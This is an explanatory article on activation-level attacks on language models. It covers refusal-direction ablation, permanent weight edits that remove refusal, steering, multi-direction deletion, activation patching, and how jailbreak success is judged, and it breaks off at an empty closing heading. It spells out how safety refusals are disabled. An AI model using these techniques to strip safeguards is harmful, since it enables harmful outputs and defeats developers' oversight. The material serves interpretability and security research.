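# Activation-level attacks and the security of model internals

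## What happens inside a language model and where it can be changed

An activation-level attack changes a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers the model computes while it runs. In an ordinary jailbreak, the attacker looks for a prompt that gets the model to fulfil a request it would normally refuse. An attacker who can alter the model's computation doesn't need such a prompt. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this refusal depends on patterns in the internal numbers. Someone who can overwrite those numbers, or the stored weights used to compute them, can therefore weaken or disable it. The subject lies between computer security and interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and several of the attacks began as interpretability tools.

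Some models are more exposed than others. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model* and run it on their own machines. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's machines, and users normally exchange only text with it.

### From a prompt to the next token

Suppose a user asks a chat model how to pick a lock. Software wraps the question in a chat template, which adds markers for where the user's turn ends and the reply begins, and splits the whole into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model looks up an *embedding*, a list of numbers that it learned for that token in training. The embedding is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running vector that each token carries through the network and that every layer updates by addition. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write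 the update for the token at position i in two steps:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on one token at a time. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) describes how each layer turns every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens up to that point, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the values. It then projects that average and adds the result to the stream. The two equations leave out normalisation and other details, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls its own version of them intentionally schematic. They still show that the contributions are added together,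 which is the property that matters most here.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the residual stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the output of every earlier layer. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Researchers say that layers "read from" and "write to" the stream, meaning that they take it as input and add to it. This description is still standard. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) applies it to single neurons and attention heads, explaining that a signal one of them writes at one layer reaches all later layers, which may transform or amplify it. A signal that an outsider adds to the stream also reaches all later layers, and they may transform or amplify it in the same way.

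After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. Whether the reply to the question about the lock opens with an apology or an explanation therefore depends on the vector at the last position of the template. Arditi and colleagues looked for the internal signs of refusal there and at the other template tokens that follow the user's instruction.

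Serving software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the *key-value cache* so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step. The model fills the cache for the whole prompt in one parallel pass, then adds one key and one value per layer for each new token. Apart from the new token, everything the model uses from the conversation so far passes through this cache, so a change to the cache could also affect the model's output.

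### Weights, activations and access

*Weights* are the numbers a model learned in training, such as the matrices that produce queries and keys. They are the same for every user and every token. *Activations* are the vectors the model computes from a particular input, one per token at each layer. A 500-token prompt in a 50-layer model yields 25,000 residual-stream vectors. Most of them disappear when the run ends, but cached state can last longer. According to OpenAI's developer guide, the keys and values of a shared prompt opening can be kept so that later requests can reuse them. They are kept for at least 30 minutes by default on GPT-5.6 and later models, with a 12-hour option, and for up to 24 hours on some older models.

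A model's *internals* are its weights, activations, embeddings and cached state. *Read access* means being able to observe them. A developer can use it to run a *probe*, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts, for instance, whether a request is harmful. An attacker can use read access to find out which activations accompany a refusal. *Write access* means being able to change the internals, and an attacker needs it to alter the model's behaviour directly. Someone who downloads a model has both kinds of access. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that users of a closed model can reach neither its weights nor its internal states.

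Write access to weights and to activations differs mainly in how long a change lasts. A change to an activation affects one run, so the attacker has to repeat it on the next, whereas a change to the weights is saved in the model file and affects every later run of that copy.

### Adding, removing and replacing

There are three basic ways to write to an activation. The table shows what each does to h = (4, 3), an activation with only two numbers, and to a second activation, (−1, 3), which differs from h only along the direction r = (1, 0). Because r has length one, the amount of h that lies along r is the dot product r·h, which is 4.

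| Operation | Rule | (4, 3) becomes | (−1, 3) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a vector | h + 2r | (6, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Removing a component | h − (r·h)r | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Replacing the whole | the activation from another run | whatever the other run held | whatever the other run held |

Adding a *steering vector* shifts both activations by the same amount, so they stay five units apart and later layers can still distinguish them. Removing the component along r, called *directional ablation*, moves both to the same point. If r were the *refusal direction*, which separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers, later layers would lose that distinction, but the second number and whatever it encodes would stay the same. Replacing the activation with one from another run, called *activation patching*, keeps nothing of the original. If the other run's activation were (1, 5),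 the result would be (1, 5), including any information about the other prompt that is unrelated to refusal.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. Where one has to intervene depends on whether one is adding or removing a component. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at a single layer, since the addition carries forward by itself. They remove a component at every layer and every token position, because otherwise a later layer could write it back. They also show that permanently editing the matrices that write to the stream has the same effect as this removal. The stream is a sum, so if none of these matrices can contribute anything along r, the total has no component along r.

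Embeddings and cached keys and values are vectors as well, and the same three operations apply to them.

### Refusing and not knowing

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. It learns to refuse requests in later training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) uses training examples that each contain a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. A "toward" term in the training objective makes the refusal more likely, and an "away" term makes the harmful answer less likely. Neither term trains the model to forget the facts in the harmful answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore argue that fine-tuning largely suppresses unwanted capabilities rather than removing them, and they cite earlier work that describes fine-tuning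 as a "wrapper" around abilities that stay much the same.

The ablation experiments support this view, at least for the models of that period. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found that, in each one, removing a single direction made the model answer harmful requests. The method needed no examples of harmful answers. Removing a direction adds no information about chemistry or fraud, so any correct information in the altered models' answers must already have been in the models.

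*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters the pretraining data of open-weight models so that they never learn the harmful material. Removing such a model's refusals would make it willing to answer, but the answer would have to come from elsewhere, such as further training or documents in the prompt. A refusal alone doesn't show whether a model knows the answer. To distinguish refusal from ignorance, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) measures whether a model produces harmful content, whether it refuses, whether it recognises a request as harmful and whether it can explain why. To get past the refusal and see what the model can produce, the experimenters supply the first ten tokens of an expected response and let the model continue.

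### Measuring whether an attack worked

Most papers in the field report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils under an attack, as scored by a specified judge. The requests come from public collections such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful instructions. Such collections can include requests that are not clearly harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined the ten prompts on political activities in one set of 160 and found only one where compliance would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy.

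An attack's measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If a model gives a harmful answer one time in a hundred, a single attempt will nearly always fail, but the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a published comparison had used the best of 392 responses from one method but only a single response from the other.

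The oldest kind of judge is a list of phrases. A reply that contains "I'm sorry" or something similar counts as a refusal, and any other reply counts as a successful attack. The method is still used because it is free and instant. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), for example, applies a list of 30 phrases to about 215,000 responses. But the method makes obvious mistakes when a model apologises and then complies, or declines in words that are not on the list.

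Researchers therefore turned to classifiers trained to recognise harmful replies and to general language models with grading instructions. These judges disagree a great deal, so the same attack could look very effective or nearly useless depending on which one scored it. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared a dedicated classifier and three general models with human majority votes on 596 responses. The classifier caught 97% of the harmful responses, and about 84% of the responses it flagged were harmful. The general models were mostly right when they flagged a response, but they caught only between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones.

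Judges that grade in a more structured way seem to be more accurate. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best was JADES, which divides a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of failed attacks as successes on the two sets. StrongREJECT, which gives refusals zero and rates other replies for how specific and convincing they are, came second. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives one overall verdict, did much worse: on the set without refusals, human labellers agreed with only 65% of the successes it reported. Each set was built by the makers of one of the six judges, which could favour that judge, but JADES also did best on the set built by another judge's makers, so this probably doesn't fully explain its result.

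*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results, with four judges performing close to chance against human labels. Its sample was hard, however, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result is therefore little guide to a judge's accuracy across all replies, but it is more useful for deciding how far to trust a reported success.

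A judge with good overall accuracy can still distort a comparison between two systems. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of successes that the judge labels as successes, and f the share of failures that it labels as successes. The measured success rate will on average be tα + f(1 − α). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rate is 60% for one (t = 0.9, f = 0.3) and 46% for the other (t = 0.76, f = 0.16). Their paper covers attacks through prompts and sets weight access aside, but the formula holds for any attack that a judge scores. An edit to a model's internals can easily change its writing style enough to shift t and f.

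An edit can also break the model. Suppose an edited model answers all 100 test requests with nonsense. A search for refusal phrases would find none, so the attack would score 100%. A classifier that looks for harmful content would also find none, so the attack would score close to 0%. Neither score shows that the model is broken, and the second is especially misleading when the edit was meant as a defence, because the broken model looks safe. Arditi and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by reporting both kinds of score, but gibberish can pass both checks because it neither refuses nor does harm.

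Checking the quality of replies directly is more informative. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a "benign garble rate", the share of harmless prompts that a defended model answers with gibberish. Its detector combines a trained classifier with simple signs of collapse, such as one token making up more than a quarter of the text. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that harm classifiers also give credit for evasive and off-topic replies, which can be fluent, so they score directness as well as coherence, along with needless refusals and general knowledge. Such checks are recent, and Brugere and colleagues found only one coherence measure and no directness measure in the earlier work they surveyed on defences against *abliteration*, a permanent weight edit that removes refusal without retraining.

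## Removing refusal by deleting a direction

Abliteration grew out of measuring the average difference between the activations a model computes when it is about to refuse and those it computes when it is about to answer. This difference defines a direction, which Arditi and colleagues deleted to remove refusal. Other researchers have since repeated the deletion on other models, but they disagree about whether this one direction accounts for refusal or is only the easiest part of it to find.

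### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each one, they recorded the activation at one layer and at one of the template tokens that follow the instruction, then averaged the two groups separately. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives a vector d, and dividing d by its length gives the refusal direction r. This calculation is usually called *difference in means*.

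Suppose again that activations have only two numbers. Two harmful instructions give (5, 1) and (7, 3), which average (6, 2). Two harmless ones give (1, 2) and (3, 2), which average (2, 2). The difference d is (4, 0), and since its length is 4, r is (1, 0). If a new harmful request produces the activation (6, 4), its component along r is 6, and directional ablation subtracts that component:

x′ = x − (r·x)r = (6, 4) − 6 × (1, 0) = (0, 4)

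The calculation doesn't use any information about what the numbers represent. It picks out the first number, the one about refusal, only because the two groups differ there, while the second number averages 2 in both. In a real model, averaging should likewise cancel topic, length and wording, but only if these vary similarly in both groups. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) computed a "harm direction" from the last token of each instruction, but 84% of their harmful instructions ended in a word, against 19% of the harmless ones. In 71 of 75 pretraining runs, the resulting direction mostly measured how the instruction ended, with the final token explaining nearly all of the variation along it.

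Each pair of layer and template token gives a candidate for r. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on further instructions and kept one that caused refusals when added and, when removed, stopped refusals while leaving harmless replies almost unchanged. They excluded the layers closest to the output, because a vector from there might only block the words that usually open a refusal. Their edited copy of Llama-3 8B still repeated a refusal sentence when asked, so the deletion seems to act on something more general than wording.

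### Making the deletion permanent

A short derivation shows why editing the weights once has the same effect as ablating r throughout every run.

Let x be the residual stream before some matrix W adds to it, and let t be the input to W. After the addition the stream holds x + Wt. Write I for the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and r rᵀ for the matrix that turns any vector into its component along r. Multiplying by I − r rᵀ then removes that component, so ablation gives

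x′ = (I − r rᵀ)(x + Wt) = (I − r rᵀ)x + (I − r rᵀ)Wt

If earlier ablations have already removed everything along r from x, then (I − r rᵀ)x is just x, and the result is

x′ = x + W′t, where W′ = (I − r rᵀ)W

Running the model with W′ therefore gives the same activation as running it with W and ablating afterwards. This assumes that the residual stream starts with no component along r, which editing the embedding matrix in the same way ensures. The edited attention and MLP output matrices then add nothing along r. Any output biases or position embedding matrix need the same edit.

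In the two-number example, multiplying a matrix by I − r rᵀ sets its first row to zero. Let W have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and let t be (1, 1). Then Wt is (3, 3), and the edited matrix W′ gives W′t = (0, 3). If the stream starts at x = (0, 4), adding Wt gives (3, 7), which ablation turns into (0, 7). Adding W′t gives (0, 7) directly. In a real model, r has nonzero components in thousands of coordinates, so the edit changes many rows slightly instead of setting one to zero.

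The edited model has the same size and structure as the original and runs in ordinary software. Someone who downloads it can use it without knowing anything about activations. Many people have published models edited this way. Arditi and colleagues estimated that editing a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing.

The equivalence can fail in some newer designs. Young (2026) points out in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that some models normalise a layer's output after the matrix multiplication and before adding it to the stream, which lets part of the deleted direction back in. This normalisation can rescale each coordinate by a different factor. For example, if r is (0.6, 0.8), the vector (4, −3) has no component along r, but doubling its first coordinate gives (8, −3), whose component along r is 2.4.

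### What the deletion did to 13 models

The main test in Arditi and colleagues' paper used the 100 harmful instructions of JailbreakBench. The 13 chat models refused nearly all of them before the deletion, and both the refusals and the share of safe replies dropped after it. For Llama-3 8B, the paper also compares deletion with subtracting d from the activations at a single layer and with fine-tuning the model on 243 harmful requests with harmful answers.

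| Change to Llama-3 8B | Replies with a refusal phrase | Replies a classifier calls safe | Loss on the model's own harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 97% | 0.195 |
| Ablating r | 1% | 15% | 0.213 |
| Subtracting d | 1% | 16% | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 8% | 0.273 |

After ablation, 1% of replies contained a refusal phrase and 15% contained no harmful content, so at least 14 replies were harmless without containing a refusal phrase. One edited model was asked for proof that the Earth is flat and explained that it is round.

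The loss in the last column measures how badly the model predicts the unedited model's replies to harmless instructions. Ablation barely raised this loss, while subtraction more than doubled it. The example suggests why. Subtracting d = (4, 0) moves the harmful activation (6, 4) to (2, 4), where its first coordinate matches the harmless average. But it also moves the harmless activation (3, 2) to (−1, 2), where the first coordinate is lower than any the unedited model produced. Ablation moves the same harmless activation only to (0, 2).

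To test the reverse, Arditi and colleagues added d to the activations while the models read 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Deleting the direction stops refusal and adding it causes refusal, so the direction influences the behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show what it represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could stand for "harm" or "danger", with refusal as a consequence. They also found that the same direction already separated harmful from harmless instructions in four models before chat training, when the models didn't yet refuse anything. If that holds generally, safety training attaches refusal to a distinction the model has already learned, though Chang and colleagues consider the question unsettled.

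The deletion was less effective on Llama-2 models given a system prompt, a text that the developer places before the conversation. On the 159 standard requests of HarmBench, the edited Qwen models of 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters gave harmful answers to between 78% and 84%. The edited Llama-2 models did so for 61% to 80% without their default system prompt, but for only 4% to 23% when Arditi and colleagues included it. Llama-2's prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, yet giving the same text to the edited Qwen models hardly reduced their harmful answers. Across 12 different system prompts, the success rate averaged 30% on Llama-2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23 points, and 77% on Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The system prompt is a weak defence because an attacker who holds the weights can leave it out. However, its effect suggests that Llama-2 could still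 refuse through some mechanism that the deletion hadn't disabled.

After the deletion, the 13 models lost less than 1% on average on tests of general knowledge, science questions, everyday reasoning and school mathematics, and most of the changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The largest drop was in Qwen 7B's mathematics score, which fell from 48.1% to 41.8%. Every model's score fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One of the questions is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, whereas the edited copy answered that there was no definitive proof and then offered reasons for a cover-up. The deletion seems to have made the model less likely to contradict the user, as well as less likely to refuse.

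Arditi and colleagues also found a link to attacks that use only text. They appended a string of nonsense words that makes Qwen 1.8B comply with harmful requests, and measured how strongly the activations pointed along r. The string reduced this to about the level of harmless instructions, while random strings of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contribute most to r shifted their attention from the request to the string. The experiment covered only one string on one small model, but it suggests that a prompt can sometimes suppress the same signal that ablation deletes.

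All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since worked on defences, but when Young compared five pairs of older and newer models, refusal was not uniformly harder to remove from the newer ones.

### Why zero may be the wrong place to stop

Ablation sets the component along r to zero. In the example, harmless activations average 2 on that axis, so the deletion goes past the point where a harmless request would normally lie. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that the method treats zero as the absence of refusal without any justification. Typical activations can lie far from zero, and a model has no particular reason to store "not refusing" as the number 0. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and their correction supplies the constant. Let ν be the harmless average and α a setting that the user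 chooses:

x′ = x − (r·x)r + (r·ν)r + αd

With α = 0, the harmful activation (6, 4) becomes (2, 4) and the harmless one (3, 2) becomes (2, 2), so both end up at the harmless average on the refusal axis. With α = 1, they become (6, 4) and (6, 2), both at the harmful average. An activation's final position on that axis therefore depends only on α, whereas with vector addition alone it also depends on where the activation started. In Marshall and colleagues' test on Llama 3 8B, the model still refused the harmful request when the addition was set to zero. Under the corrected formula, it answered both kinds of request at α = 0 and refused both at α = 1.

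They tested the method on ten open models and used a larger language model to judge whether each reply was a refusal. Control was imperfect, as the method worked best on Llama 3 8B at settings slightly outside the intended range, around −0.5 and 1.5, and several other models resisted every steering method tested. The most striking result came from a version of RWKV, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Plain ablation made it output a stream of numbers and word fragments, whereas the corrected formula made it comply fluently.

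The overshoot matters more when the harmless average is far from zero compared with the normal spread. In the example, harmless values of 1 and 3 put zero just outside the usual range, and a model would probably still work. If the values were 101 and 103, ablation would move every activation far outside the range that the later layers normally receive. Marshall and colleagues found that ablation changed activations much more drastically in RWKV than in Llama 2. Arditi and colleagues' 13 transformers lost little in capability tests, which suggests that they were mostly closer to the first case. The objection therefore doesn't overturn their result, but a model that breaks after ablation isn't evidence that refusal and general ability are inseparable, because the overshoot may have caused the damage.

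### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues' experiments show that one direction is often enough to switch refusal on or off. The title of their paper says that refusal is mediated by a single direction, but the experiments leave open whether other directions would work as well, or whether deleting more of them would work better.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions by training them. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent while leaving the model unchanged. They trained it with the aim that deleting it would make the model answer harmful requests but leave harmless replies as they were, and that adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests. As an attack, deleting the trained vector was about as effective as deleting the difference in means, and the drop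 in TruthfulQA scores was 40% smaller on average across seven models. On Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 61.1 to 56.7 with the trained vector and to 52.8 with the difference in means.

They then trained several perpendicular vectors at once and required every mixture of them to act as a refusal direction too. The mixtures may use only positive amounts of each vector, because adding the opposite of a refusal direction would weaken refusal. The set of these mixtures is called a *concept cone*. For example, if (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span a concept cone, then (0.6, 0.8, 0) is also in it, and deleting any of the three should stop the model from refusing.

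Deleting one of several perpendicular directions is enough to remove refusal even though the others remain, possibly because the model refuses only when later layers receive several signals together. Another possible explanation is that deleting one direction at an early layer changes what the following layers compute, which can weaken a perpendicular direction further on. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduce a stricter test, *representational independence*, which requires that intervening on one direction leave the other unaffected throughout the network. They report several refusal directions that pass it.

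These results are evidence that more than one vector can control refusal. They are weaker evidence about how the model works without intervention, because optimisation can find a vector that produces the right outputs even if the model rarely uses it. The trained directions also depend partly on the older method, since the example answers used in training came from models with the difference-in-means direction deleted.

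Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, tested whether deleting several directions together works better than deleting one. They used a self-organising map, which fits a grid of points to data so that neighbours on the grid stay close together in the data. They fitted a map of 16 points to the activations of 4,000 harmful prompts, then subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from each point to get 16 directions. They proved that a map with one point settles near the average of the data, so difference in means is a special case of their method.

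In the earlier example, placing two points on the harmful activations (5, 1) and (7, 3) and subtracting (2, 2) would give the directions (3, −1) and (5, 1). Both point partly towards refusal, but together they span the whole plane, so deleting both completely from a two-number activation would leave nothing. A real activation has thousands of dimensions, so deleting a few leaves most of them intact. Each additional deletion still removes part of the activation, which Young counts as a drawback of the approach.

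Piras and colleagues searched for the most effective sets of two to seven directions and tested them on the 159 HarmBench requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The third column shows results for one direction trained by Wollschläger and colleagues' method, and the last shows results for whichever set size did best on each model.

| Model | No deletion | Difference in means | One trained direction | Two map directions | Best of two to seven |
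|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 59 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0 | 15 | 32 | 82 | 88 |
| Qwen 7B | 43 | 81 | 83 | 84 | 88 |
| Qwen 14B | 46 | 75 | 46 | 75 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13 | 88 | 89 | 89 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 | 78 | 76 | 89 | 96 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 | 39 | 92 | 93 | 96 |
| Mistral 7B with a defence | 0 | 5 | 1 | 16 | 26 |

Deleting several directions worked best on every model, but the advantage varied a lot. On Gemma 2, deleting one well-chosen direction was nearly as effective as deleting any set, so difference in means did poorly more because it picked a bad direction than because several were needed. The Llama-3 8B results seem to be better evidence for using several directions, since neither single direction got past 32% and two together reached 82%.

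Even this comparison has problems. Arditi and colleagues had reduced the same model's refusals to 1% with a single direction, although on different requests and with a cruder measure. They took that direction from an earlier template token, while Piras and colleagues always used the last one. On Llama-2 7B, Piras and colleagues tried to reproduce the original paper's 22.6% and got zero. They also chose their sets of directions by searching for high attack success, and they report results for two to seven directions but not for the best single point on the map. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the search rather than the number of directions.

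The map directions are also fairly similar to one another, unlike the perpendicular vectors that span a cone. Piras and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal occupies a curved region of activation space, which one straight line can only approximate. In Llama-2 7B, deleting seven directions reduced the distance between the harmful and harmless averages from 8.82 to 2.18, and the spread among harmful activations from 5.85 to 1.25. The smaller spread means the model had lost much of what distinguished one harmful request from another at that point. An attack success rate can't show whether losing this information affected the quality of the answers.

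### Different reasons for refusing

A model may refuse a request because it is dangerous, because the model lacks the necessary information, or because the user has assumed the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety and policy refusals were more similar to one another than to the directions for refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

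The directions nevertheless had almost the same effect when added. Joad and colleagues built a test of 200 prompts on which the unsteered model refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. As they steered harder along any of the 11 directions, refusals of harmful requests rose, and mistaken refusals of harmless ones rose with them at nearly the same rate. The model's manner of refusing did change with the direction. Some directions led to statements of policy, others to requests for missing details or to a softer evasion.

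This could mean that all 11 directions feed into one decision about whether to refuse, while each also carries information about how to phrase the refusal. Joad and colleagues found evidence consistent with this using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features. Many kinds of refusal shared a core of features, while a long tail of other features was specific to particular styles.

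But similar results under steering are weak evidence of a single mechanism. Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 overlap, so adding 10 units along one also adds 5 units along the other, and the shared part could account for most of the effect. The reported strengths also pushed both refusal rates close to their maximum, where differences are hard to see. And the result covers only directions computed as differences in means. Wollschläger and colleagues found that their trained directions produced more refusals of harmful requests than difference-in-means directions did, for the same number of mistaken refusals, so the choice of direction can affect the trade-off.

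Deleting directions revealed differences that adding them had not. When Joad and colleagues deleted the safety direction, refusals of dangerous requests fell sharply, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusals much more broadly.

Deleting one direction often seems to be enough to remove a model's refusals of harmful requests, which is what matters to an attacker. The stronger claim, that refusal *is* one direction, is hard to maintain given these experiments together. As Young observes, a model can represent refusal in many dimensions without an attacker having to delete all of them.

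### Twelve models from one recipe

The studies so far each searched for directions in a finished model, so their results can't show whether the directions come from the training data or from chance in one training run. Chang and colleagues addressed this in October 2026 with models of one billion parameters. They took three pretraining runs on the same data that differed only in their random seed, and gave each run the same safety training four times with different seeds, producing 12 models.

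The experimenters computed a refusal direction for each model and removed it with the permanent weight edit. Before the edit, the models failed to refuse 22% to 30% of harmful requests that contained no jailbreak wording. When the experimenters took the direction from the layer and token position that worked best for each model, this rate rose to between 80% and 98%. Across all 12 models, it increased by a factor of 2.8 to 4.3. Deleting a random direction in three of the models changed the rate by no more than 2.5 percentage points, so the effect doesn't come from arbitrary damage to the model.

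The increase depended on the layer and position chosen. With one layer and position fixed in advance for all 12 models, the rate doubled in only ten. In the other two, both from the same pretraining run, it rose by factors of 1.9 and 1.8, compared with about 4 at their own best locations. In five models, no candidate direction met Arditi and colleagues' limit on changes to harmless replies, so Chang and colleagues dropped the limit for those models. Deletion may therefore have been less precise in them, although incoherent replies to plain harmful requests stayed at or below 0.5%. The measure counts any coherent reply that isn't a refusal, so it doesn't show whether such small models gave useful answers.

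Refusal directions from different pretraining runs were nearly perpendicular, and deleting one taken from another run had between −2% and 3% of the effect of deleting the model's own. A direction from the same pretraining run worked about as well as the model's own on average, even when it came from a copy with a different safety-training seed.

Two models can share a mechanism even if their directions are nearly perpendicular, because each run can arrange its internal axes differently. For example, one model might store the harmful–harmless distinction in the first number of its activations and another in the second. The first model's direction, (1, 0), would then have to be rotated 90 degrees to (0, 1) to work in the second model. Chang and colleagues looked for such a rotation by giving two models the same instructions and finding the rotation that best matched their activations. A rotation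 preserves lengths and angles, so it can't create a refusal direction that wasn't in the original vector.

After rotation, the foreign direction achieved 90% of the effect of the model's own direction on average, with a median of 99%. The experimenters had decided in advance that success required at least half of the effect and a clear lead over a control rotation. The foreign direction met this standard in 11 of the 12 models and reached 43% in the twelfth. The control, a rotation fitted to activations from mismatched instructions, achieved 4% on average. Fitting the rotation requires activations from both models, so an attacker can't use this method on a model whose internals they can't access.

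The result also bears on the dispute about single directions. In one group of models, rotated directions removed refusal as fully as the model's own direction, or nearly as fully, even though their cosine with any of the model's own candidates was only about 0.5. In another group, directions with cosines above 0.9 achieved only 59% to 79% of the effect. Chang and colleagues conclude that a rotation can carry a working direction from one run to another, but that this doesn't show that the target model uses the same direction. The low-cosine directions may have succeeded because there was little refusal left to remove, but that can't explain why the high-cosine ones fell short.

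Prompt attacks transferred less reliably between models. Of the 91 jailbreak templates studied, the one that worked best on one model was also the best on another in 67% of comparisons when both models came from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% when they came from different runs on the same data. The pattern of which jailbreak prompts succeeded had an average correlation of 0.98 between models from the same run and 0.81 between models from different runs.

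To see how much of this difference depends on the refusal direction, Chang and colleagues took each jailbreak prompt and shifted a model's activation along that model's own refusal direction until its position, relative to the model's normal range, matched the position in a model from another run. Changing this one number per prompt moved the model's pattern of successful jailbreaks about halfway towards the other run's, closing 49% of the gap between the two correlations over 12 pairs. Giving the same numbers to the wrong prompts moved the pattern further away. The rest of the gap must come from something that the projection onto one direction at that layer doesn't capture.

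## Patching activations and disabling single components

Deleting a direction from the residual stream can stop a model from refusing, but it doesn't show which parts of the model put the refusal signal there. To find those parts, researchers use activation patching: they copy an activation from one run into another and see whether the behaviour carries over with it. An attacker can also patch activations to suppress a refusal, or disable the attention heads, neurons or other components that patching identifies.

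### Testing what causes a refusal

In *Activation Surgery*, Jenny, Dentan and colleagues (2026) pair the prompt "How to make a bomb?", which a chat model refuses, with "How to make a book?", which it answers. To test one activation, an experimenter saves it while the model runs on the second prompt, then runs the model on the first prompt and replaces the corresponding activation with the saved one. The later layers then compute as usual. If the model no longer refuses, changing that activation was enough to prevent the refusal.

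The content of the reply also helps show what the patch changed. If the model explains bookbinding, the patch has carried over the other prompt's topic, but if it answers the question about the bomb, the patch has removed something closer to refusal itself. Patching the last token's entire residual stream after the final layer always produces the other prompt's next token, because the model computes that token from this vector alone. This may partly explain why Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, found the largest effects in late layers when they patched 256 pairs of prompts in three model families. Patching the output of a single attention head is more informative because it leaves the rest of the stream in place.

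An experimenter can also copy activations from the harmful run into the harmless one and see whether the model starts to refuse. The two tests can give different results. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) reports that releasing an answer is more local than restoring a refusal. Refusal is also hard to score because it unfolds over several tokens. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives this as the reason that attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching, works well for single-token outputs but not for refusal.

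Negative results are harder to interpret. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that patching one attention head at a time at the final token reversed at most 3 of 49 mistaken refusals of harmless requests. None of the 15 heads tested reversed any of ten refusals of harmful requests. Ten is a small sample, so a head that could reverse a quarter of such refusals would still reverse none of the ten about 6% of the time.

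Even if disabling a head reliably has no effect, the head may still matter. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component along the refusal direction exceeds 3, and two heads each add 4. Disabling either one leaves 4, so the model still refuses, and testing the heads one at a time would suggest that neither matters. A later head can also compensate for an earlier one, adding 4 only when the earlier head's signal is missing. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, repeats its search to find such backups. It also replaces each neuron's value with the neuron's average on safe requests, because setting the value to zero can disturb later layers in ways unrelated to safety.

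### Using a patch as an attack

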